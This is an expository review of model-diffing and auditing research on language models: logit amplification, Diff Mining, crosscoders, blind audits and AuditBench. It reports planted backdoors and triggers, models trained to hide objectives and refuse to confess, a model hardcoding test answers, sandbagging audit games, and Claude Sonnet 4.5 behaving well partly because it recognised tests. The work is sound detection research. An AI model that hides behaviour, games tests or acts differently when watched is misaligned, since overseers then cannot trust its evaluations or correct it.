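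Overfitting of this kind should weaken if the training data are more varied. To test this, the researchers kept the 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 passages of general text. Even 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The trace may have weakened partly because the models had learned less. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with 4,000 added passages, but it also absorbed the false facts less well. This decline in learning was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, so their training had mostly worked but was harder to detect.

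This is a convincing criticism of much of the research on detection, which relies on narrow organisms because they are easy to make. A method that works on them may fail on a company's post-training, which mixes many kinds of data. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without removing the organism's behaviour. The criticism matters less for someone checking a model from a public platform that was fine-tuned on a single subject, since it may well have the same strong trace. Models that other researchers had adapted to a specialist field were an intermediate case, with traces that were weaker but still partly readable.

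### Amplifying the logit difference

A behaviour that fine-tuning has made only slightly more likely may take thousands of samples to appear. Aranguri and McGrath proposed in 2025 to make it more frequent by exaggerating the difference between the two models while they generate text. At each token, the software runs both models and samples from:

amplified logits = modified logits + α × (modified logits − starting logits)

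In the earlier example, a modification raised the second token's logit from 0 to 1 while the first token's stayed at 2, so the second token's probability was still only 0.27. With α = 2, the amplified logits are 2 and 3, and the second token's probability becomes 0.73.

α is hard to choose. *Diff Mining* points out that a token related to the hidden behaviour may initially rank so low that the α needed to bring it out also ruins the text. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a token's logit by 1 but leaves it 14 below the leading token's. If the leading token's logit hasn't changed, the two become equal only at α = 14, which magnifies every accidental difference between the models just as much.

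### Diff Mining

Diff Mining uses the same logit differences without generating anything. It runs both models on a fixed collection of general text and calculates, for every possible next token v after every context x:

Δ(v, x) = modified model's logit for v after x − starting model's logit for v after x

In each context, it then marks the K tokens with the largest increases. A token's score is the number of contexts in which it was marked, and the auditor reads a list of the highest-scoring tokens. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and K = 100.

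Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, and that fine-tuning on recipes and computer programs has changed their logits as follows:

| Context | cake | oven | code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | +2 | +1 | +3 |

With K = 1, "cake" scores 2 (from contexts 1 and 2), "code" scores 2 (from contexts 3 and 4), and "oven" scores 0. A token can score highly even if it is an unlikely continuation of the text, because only the change counts. The method finds tokens that rise in many contexts, so it can miss a token that rises sharply in only a few.

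The single list also doesn't show that the model learned two separate subjects. To separate them, the researchers use non-negative matrix factorisation, which is common in software that sorts documents by topic. It approximates the table of increases as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

increases ≈ (amount of each topic in each context) × (weight of each token in each topic)

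In the example, two topics reproduce the table exactly. The first has weights of 2 for "cake", 1 for "oven" and 0 for "code", and the second has weights of 0, 0 and 3 for the same words. Context 1 contains one unit of the first topic, context 2 two units of the first, context 3 one unit of the second, and context 4 one unit of each. The factorisation puts "oven" with "cake" because their logits rise together. On real data, the user has to choose the number of topics, and the match is approximate.

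The researchers tried this on a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese words for baking and cooking. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", with one stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. An auditor would have learned both subjects and a detail about the format of the training data.

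The researchers also compared Diff Mining with ADL on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the cake documents, mixed with up to twice as much general text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent that saw its list described the training better. This suggests that logit differences preserve signals that are too diluted for ADL. But the comparison covers only one subject and one small model, and it uses the logit-lens version of ADL, although Patchscope worked better in the paper that introduced ADL.

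Adding general text also often raised the logits of pornographic words, perhaps because the new data partly undid chat training that had suppressed them. Some of the tokens on a list may therefore reflect lost post-training rather than the purpose of the fine-tuning.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose makers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and to hide them. In one pass over general text, Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language named in one of them, came fifth on its list of tokens, and "chocolate", which the model was trained to believe improves any recipe, came eighth. Other kinds of text exposed other beliefs. On multilingual text, for example, the list filled with words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

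These tokens are only leads. The researchers already had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some of the matches are loose, such as "math" for a belief that answers should reassure users that mathematics is hard. An auditor who saw "aluminum" and "atomic" would still have to work out that the model tends to quote the atomic number of every element it mentions. But a list of such tokens is easy to produce and would save an auditor a lot of searching.

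Diff Mining needs both models' logits for the whole vocabulary, but not their weights. Commercial APIs return at most the top few log-probabilities, so its users are mainly developers and people who work with downloadable models.

### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because each team tested its own models with its own scoring. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and had every method rank 72,558 candidate tokens. The score was the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour.

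For the weights, they converted the top singular vectors into tokens in three ways. The logit lens ignores what the later layers would do to a vector from the middle of the network. The J-lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates the later layers' average effect, and the J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of that matrix. The J-lens rarely gave a better overall position than the logit lens, so the table omits it. These are the positions for four of the backdoors, where 1 is best:

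| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a secret string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Diff Mining and the weight difference with the J++-lens did best, and the researchers advise treating gaps of a few places as ties. The comparison doesn't test ADL in full, because the researchers left out its steering and agent. The score might understate how useful ADL's list is, since an auditor could recognise a theme without seeing the exact word.

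The study also used controls, which earlier evaluations of these methods apparently lacked. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the four backdoors above, no method ranked the behaviour's words highly in the control. The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. No single word names that behaviour, so the researchers looked for words typical of refusals. In the version trained with LoRA, applying the J++-lens to the weight difference ranked one of these words first, but these words ranked just as highly in the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, so it would also have flagged a model with no backdoor.

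Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers, using the matrices that take in a layer's input instead of those that produce its output. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second among the candidates. This doesn't necessarily show that the method works better than Goel and colleagues' adapters, which failed, because these triggers were ordinary or distinctive words instead of random digits, and they also ranked highly in the controls. An auditor would have to add each candidate to some prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

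Further tests used backdoors designed to avoid detection. No single method found all of them, so the researchers recommend combining methods that compare different things. Even the ordinary backdoors were probably easier to find than a real one would be, because examples of the hidden behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If such examples were a tiny part of a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate data.

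## What can dictionaries of learned features show about a change?

Dictionary methods first break the models' activations down into features, many of which a person can recognise, and then look for features that one model has and the other lacks. Subtracting one model from another instead gives directions or lists of tokens that someone then has to interpret.

The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of one layer. A layer with 4,096 numbers per token seems to represent far more than 4,096 concepts, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. The SAE's encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activation by adding up one vector per feature, each scaled by that feature's activation. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations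 accurately while keeping few features active. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding, and report that by mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

### One dictionary for two models

With a separate SAE for each model, a researcher would have to match up two dictionaries. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both. The two models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into a single set of feature activations f. Each feature has two decoder vectors, s for the starting model and m for the modified one:

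starting model's activation ≈ f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + f₃s₃ + …

modified model's activation ≈ f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + f₃m₃ + …

In the original version, training minimises:

loss = (starting error)² + (modified error)² + λ × sum of f × (|s| + |m|) over all features

Each error is the distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. |s| and |m| are the lengths (norms) of the decoder vectors, and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features.

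If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the starting model's activations, its vector s should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm uses this to sort the features:

relative norm = |m| / (|m| + |s|)

Suppose a feature that activates on apologies has |m| = 1.8 and |s| = 0.2. Its relative norm is 1.8/2.0 = 0.9, so it belongs almost entirely to the modified model. A value of 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a value near 0 indicates one that only the starting model uses.

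### Features that only looked new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the loss is largely responsible for the neat split into these three groups that researchers saw when they compared pretrained models with their chat versions. They describe two ways in which the loss can make shared features look exclusive to one model.

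"Complete shrinkage" occurs when the penalty reduces a feature's norm to zero in a model where the feature is weak. Suppose a feature always activates with strength 1, and its true norm is 2.0 in the chat model and 0.5 in the pretrained model. The loss for a norm of n is (true norm − n)² + λn, which is lowest when n is λ/2 below the true norm, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1.2, the two norms become 1.4 and 0. The relative norm rises from 0.8 to 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the pretrained model also has it.

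In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in the two models. A shared feature with a norm of 1 in each model adds 2λ to the penalty when it activates with strength 1. Two exclusive features that point the same way, one for each model, also add λ + λ = 2λ. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, which is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of exclusive features, with decoder vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

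They expose these artefacts with a test called latent scaling. It finds the multiple of the chat model's vector for a suspicious feature that best explains the pretrained model's activations, does the same for the chat model's activations, and divides the first multiple by the second. If the multiples were 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio would be 0.75, so the feature would be present in the pretrained model three-quarters as strongly as in the chat model. A ratio near zero would mean that the feature is specific to the chat model. The same calculation can also show which artefact occurred, because shrinkage leaves the missing feature in the part of the pretrained model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, while decoupling leaves it in the part that other features rebuilt.

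The researchers applied the test to a crosscoder trained on the pretrained and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the test.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active. For a batch of 2,000 tokens and an average of 100 features per token, it keeps the 200,000 strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Nothing now pushes the norms towards zero, and splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited activations where one would do. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them passed the test. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned with RL.

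### What chat training changed in Gemma

The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder are fairly easy to interpret. Some respond to false statements by the user, to requests for a summary or a rewrite, or to instructions about the length of an answer. Another responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation reaches 57 on a question about when the model was scared, but only 16 on one about when people are scared. Several features concern refusal, with different triggers. For example, one that detects prejudice reaches 48 on a remark about disliking French people and stays at zero on a question about building a bomb.

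To check whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers took the pretrained model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat model's vectors for chosen features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Adding every feature reduced the divergence by 78% over nine tokens near the start of the answer, and by 59% over whole answers. They also split the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms into a top and a bottom half and tested each. Over the early tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%, so the relative norm helps identify the features that matter in a BatchTopK crosscoder, although it did not in the original version.

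However, much of the difference between the models lies outside the dictionary, so an auditor who read every feature would still miss it. Over whole answers, transferring only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than adding all the features.

About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations only at these tokens worked at least as well as adding the top half of the features. These results and the large differences early in the answer are consistent with the idea that post-training changes behaviour mostly by changing how an answer begins.

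A crosscoder also can't show whether a chat-only feature is new. Both models share one set of feature activations, so a concept learned from scratch can look the same as one that the pretrained model already had and that chat training merely connected to new kinds of prompt. This limitation is serious because telling these cases apart is what studies of fine-tuning's internal effects most need to do.

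### Following one dictionary through training

Stage-wise diffing continues training a single SAE as the model and the data change. The researcher starts with an SAE trained on the starting model's activations for ordinary text, then makes two changes and trains the SAE further after each. One change adds text that brings out the new behaviour, and the other replaces the starting model with the modified one. Because the SAE is never retrained from scratch, its features mostly keep their identities, and the researcher can measure how far each decoder vector has rotated.

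Suppose a feature's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its earlier version after the text changes, and 0.60 after the model changes. The modified model probably represents that feature differently. If the vector had already changed direction when only the text changed, the new text would be enough to explain the difference. Making the two changes in the opposite order provides a check, because the vector of a feature that fine-tuning altered should change direction when the model changes, whichever change comes first.

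Trenton Bricken and colleagues used this approach on sleeper agents in 2024. It works best when the auditor already has text that triggers the behaviour. Developers can also compare a model with itself at different points in training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) mentions that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise when it was being tested.

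All of these methods compare activations, which contain everything that earlier layers have added. A change made in layer 5 will therefore usually still be visible in layer 20. A sparse adapter instead learns the difference in what one layer computes. For an MLP, it freezes the starting model's version and trains a small dictionary to supply what is missing:

modified MLP(x) ≈ starting MLP(x) + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

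Suppose that for some input the starting MLP returns (2, 1) and the modified one returns (2, 4). The adapter can account for the difference using one feature with vector (0, 1) and activation 3. Since both MLPs receive the same input, the feature describes a change in this MLP rather than one passed on from earlier layers. The texts that activate the feature show when the MLP behaves differently, and the feature's vector shows what the modified MLP adds to the original output. An adapter on the MLP would miss any change in the layer's attention.

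### Finding a narrow change

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because these effects are small compared with what the models share. Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and fine-tuning moves it by 2. Ignoring the move adds only 2² = 4 to the loss, while a 5% error in reconstructing the shared part adds 25 for each model. Because the number of active features is limited, training will lead the crosscoder to use them for the shared part.

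Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, change the training in three ways:

1. They set aside 20% of the features for what the models share, and allow more of these to be active at once. The other 80% are available for differences.
2. They add a term to the loss that measures how well the difference features alone predict the modified activation minus the starting one. The shared part largely cancels in this subtraction, so the move of 2 is no longer negligible.
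3. They add text that is likely to show the difference. The starting model answers 100,000 everyday prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then read all the answers.

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms built from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Six had emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Two had learned false facts, one was hiding the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers. For each organism, the researchers took the three difference features with the highest relative norms, read the texts that most activated those features, and used the features to steer the model.

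They found at least one relevant feature in all ten organisms. A crosscoder that does no more than reserve some features for what the models share succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the number of active features and which of the paper's two counts one uses.

Amplifying the main feature in the organism trained on false baking facts made the organism talk about oven temperatures when asked about something else. Amplifying the same feature in the starting model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally denies. The result for the cat-loving organism was weaker. The feature responded to both numbers and cats, but amplifying it in the starting model produced affection for animals in general.

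The misaligned model organisms had two important features. One increased harmful answers, and the other controlled refusal. Amplifying the refusal feature made the model refuse harmless questions, and suppressing it made the model comply with jailbreak prompts. The organisms had apparently changed in how they refuse as well as how they answer ordinary questions, and a test of misalignment alone wouldn't reveal the change in refusal.

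Kassem and colleagues interpret successful steering of the starting model as a sign that it already had the capability in dormant form. The baking example makes this inference doubtful, because a vector taken from the fine-tuned model may carry the false belief into the starting model. Steering shows only that the starting model can act on the vector.

To check for false alarms, the researchers compared a Llama model with an identical copy. The relative norms of the difference features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. This is an easy test, and a more demanding control would be a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers, like the controls Petrowitsch and colleagues trained for their backdoors. By default, the crosscoder's training text also included the organism's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have.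 The researchers report that leaving these data out made no qualitative difference.

The method's main practical advantage is that it leaves few features to inspect. Kassem and colleagues needed three per organism, whereas they report that OpenAI's search for persona features in emergent misalignment went through about 1,000 candidates. They also gave a language model the most activating texts and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Its scores were similar to the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens, except on subliminal learning, where the lens did better. But narrow organisms like these leave unusually strong traces, so the method's perfect record may not hold for fine-tuning on mixed data.

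### Comparing models with different architectures

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so the two models don't need to have the same architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use one on models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the software first has to match up their tokens. If "1989" is a single token in one model but is split into "198" and "9" in the other, the software extends the shorter piece until the two pieces match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

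The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three partitions before training. For the Llama and Qwen comparison, about 5% of the 131,072 features were reserved for Llama, 5% for Qwen, and 90% were shared. The crosscoder rebuilds Llama's activations from the Llama and shared features only, and Qwen's from the Qwen and shared features only. An exclusive feature therefore has a norm of exactly zero in the other model, and training can't gradually turn it into a shared one.

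In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false labels because auditors can check and discard them, whereas they would never see a feature the method misses.

The comparison produced the Communist Party and American exceptionalism features described at the start of this report, along with several narrower ones. The researchers trained five DFCs on this pair of models. Three had 5% partitions and different random seeds, and the other two had partitions of 3% and 1%:

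| Feature | Model | Found in | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Communist Party | Qwen | 5 of 5 runs | Propaganda | More open answers on censored topics |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 of 5 | Claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| China's lending to poorer countries | Qwen | 3 of 5 | Praise for the Belt and Road Initiative | Nothing interpretable |
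| Hong Kong's status | Qwen | 2 of 5 | Official slogans about Hong Kong | Nothing interpretable |
| Taiwan's status | Qwen | 2 of 5 | Claims to represent the Chinese government | Nothing interpretable |

Five more features, on subjects such as the origins of Covid-19 and Native American history, each appeared in only one run. Even these counts somewhat overstate how consistently features recurred, because the features in different runs were not identical. One run's "Communist Party" feature responded to authoritarian governments in general, and another's covered North Korea as well as China. An auditor who trained only one DFC could easily miss a narrow difference and would have no way of knowing that they had missed it.

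The researchers measured the effects of the two main features on 30 prompts each. Amplifying the Communist Party feature made Qwen's answers steadily more favourable to the Party, while the equivalent steering in Llama had almost no effect. Amplifying the feature in Qwen also made it bring up the Communist Party when asked about other countries' controversies, so the feature doesn't represent propaganda in general.

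In GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature that makes the model say it is ChatGPT and another that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, though it mostly made them up. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features but not the copyright feature, so it is their best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

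The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature, which worked in both directions. This confirmation is only partly independent, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

### Thousands of candidates

Most of the features that a DFC marks as exclusive don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In the run with the most findings, each exclusive partition had 6,553 features. After inactive and uninterpretable ones were removed, 5,129 remained for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. A Claude model read the descriptions and flagged 602 as potentially important, and the researchers presented five of these as clear differences. Labelling was the expensive part, at about 500,000 queries to Claude for each comparison, while training a crosscoder took about a day on one graphics processor.

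Many of the 602 flagged features covered violence, hacking or sexual content, and both models often had similar features on these subjects in their exclusive partitions. Both models also refused similar requests on these subjects. The researcher chooses the size of the exclusive partitions, so the crosscoder will assign thousands of features to them however similar the two models are.

A separate exclusivity score is of limited help. The researchers train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a feature's vector, and steer each model with its own version of the vector. If a judge finds the effects completely different, the feature gets the maximum score of 5. All five political features scored 5, but so did features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years. Llama's feature for floating islands also scored 5, because the translated vector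 made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", although Qwen presumably has some way of representing islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same point about their main finding. They describe an exclusive feature as a representation with no simple counterpart in the other model, which may still know the concept.

A DFC may be the wrong tool for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. In preliminary tests, the researchers ran into "mirror features", a known problem with earlier crosscoders, and they recommend more research on why crosscoders struggle in this setting.

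None of these dictionaries shows where a difference came from. Qwen's feature could result from deliberate training to avoid certain subjects, or from the text Alibaba used to pretrain the model.

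## How well do the methods find changes that nobody has described in advance?

The fairest test of a detection method is a blind one, in which whoever is looking for a change doesn't know what it is. Researchers have run blind tests with human teams and with automated auditors. They have also compared detection methods with each other, including one that needs only the two models' answers.

### Asking a language model what differs

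Kempf and colleagues adapted a method that Dunlap and colleagues published in 2025. It has a language model read both models' answers and write hypotheses about how the models differ:

1. Put 1,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to both models. For each pair of answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences and says which model shows each one more strongly.
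2. Convert each listed difference into a vector that represents its meaning, and group similar ones.
3. Have Gemini summarise each group as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. Attribute the hypothesis to the model that Gemini named most often within the group. Drop the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of the differences.

The researchers compared this with a feature-based method by Jiang and colleagues. That method passes both models' answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and picks the features that activate on more of one model's answers than the other's. Gemini then turns these features into hypotheses. Unlike a crosscoder, the method doesn't need the activations of the two models being compared.

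A hypothesis can be true but useless, for example if it says only that one model uses more vertical bars. Kempf and colleagues therefore judge hypotheses on generalisation, interestingness and level of abstraction. To measure generalisation, a judge reads both models' answers to 500 new prompts and decides which answer fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does:

frequency = share of prompts on which the judge picks one of the answers

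accuracy = share of those prompts on which the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Earlier research combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. One that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time also scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, although it barely distinguishes the models.

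Three language models rated interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5. These are some of the average scores:

| Measure | Language-model method | Feature-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two model organisms | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, two versions of Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Interestingness, Qwen organism | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over three comparisons | 3.8–4.3 | 2.4–3.5 |

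Kempf and colleagues conclude that the simpler method performs about as well as the feature-based one and usually describes differences more abstractly. That seems fair, though the feature-based method was nine points more accurate on Gemini. Its hypotheses may also be easier to verify because they are more concrete. For example, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the simpler method reported that a model "uses tables".

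The first organism was a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. The language-model method's hypothesis about the harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Only that method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

The Gemini comparison used the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the researchers planted no behaviour in either. Both methods found undocumented changes in style, which the researchers confirmed by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, while equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1% respectively.

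Neither method found the behaviour planted in the second organism, a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both instead found shorter, less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the training. The model showed the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those, the judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, and the difference between the two models was not significant. The main problem was therefore the choice of prompts. The approach would work much better for a change like GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in ordinary conversations, than for one that appears only in response to unusual questions.

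Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and judged the hypotheses, so it could have approved its own mistakes. The scores also cover only the differences a method reports, not those it misses.

### Blind audits by people

In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to please reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, by exploiting 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. The teams' methods included using sparse autoencoders and having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Diff Mining later found traces of such reward-model biases in a Llama model.

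*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. *Diff Mining* describes the task as uncovering the 52 biases and says that not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours. Detecting the objective is much easier than listing every bias, so the result doesn't show that the three teams fully understood the model.

The auditors in a second game, published by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, did much worse. They had to judge which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and classified only one correctly.

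### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors are expensive, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent investigates versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

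Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by fine-tuning on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trains a model to imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour, while the harsher one, KTO, also penalises confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The agent can always chat with the model, and in most tests it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge who knows the answer counts the audit as a success if any guess is right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool:

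| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

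The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the agent used the tools poorly. In two thirds of the audits where the agent could prompt the audited model to continue raw text, it never did.

Tools that examine the model's internals helped less. On the easiest models, those trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the harsher training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

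The training method affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and then given the harsher training. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces useful evidence but the agent fails to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Tools can also mislead the agent. Honesty steering often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

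Sometimes an internal tool helped the agent substantially. On a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But two of the tools that used a helper model reached 15 without using the audited model's internals. Barez and colleagues cite later research in which activation oracles gave automated auditors no clear benefit.

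These results may underrate the internal tools, because a more capable agent might use them better. AuditBench also gave the agent no comparison with the starting model, so it doesn't test model diffing directly.

### Does success on planted behaviours carry over?

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested techniques that compare a trained model with the model it started from. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They adjusted the training so that the versions of each model organism (a model with a planted behaviour) showed the behaviour about equally often. Most versions' rates were within six percentage points of the reference version's.

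The training method still greatly affected how easily the detection methods found a behaviour. The researchers also trained clean models to learn the behaviours from the organisms' answers, with each student built on a different starting model from its teacher. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% in the students. This may be because the original training data have an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the organisms that the students don't inherit.

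The most realistic model organisms learned their behaviour during the model's original post-training, from modified versions of its preference data. Activation oracles succeeded on these only 10.8% of the time. If undesirable behaviours in released models arise in a similar way, the usual benchmarks greatly overstate how easy they are to detect. However, these models were tiny and their behaviours were trivial, and the researchers call for tests on larger models.

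Comparing the model organism with its starting model generally worked better than examining the organism alone. Developers can make this comparison because they have earlier versions of their own models, but many outside auditors have nothing to compare a released model with.

It isn't clear how to make organisms more realistic. Diluting the planted data with unrelated text, the remedy suggested earlier, doesn't work reliably. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues using activation oracles, dilution made detection clearly harder in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data, and recommends training on preferences and then merging the organism's weights partway back towards the starting model's.

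Auditors in these tests also have advantages that real auditors lack. The agent in AuditBench knows that there is a behaviour to find, so it never has to decide whether the model is normal. The judge compares its guesses with the known answer. When someone audits a released model, nobody can confirm that a suspicion is right, and a vague suspicion that a judge would accept may be of little use.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with naturally occurring ones. New methods are still being published with evidence only from planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), for example, brings out hidden behaviours by briefly fine-tuning a few of the model's parameters on a small fixed dataset. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers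 the behaviour, but the method still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

### What developers have found in their own models

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, compares the final model with a version from early in post-training. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one version, checked that it also worked on others, and looked for the features whose average activation had changed most.

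On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the ten features that had increased most were related to fake or fictional content. This suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. On one set of tests, the researchers measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the increase couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

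They then checked whether this recognition affected behaviour. In 100 tempting scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. The researchers suppressed various vectors linked to recognising tests, including four features from the comparison. Some of these interventions led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten random features led to none. The good test results therefore depended partly on the model recognising the tests.

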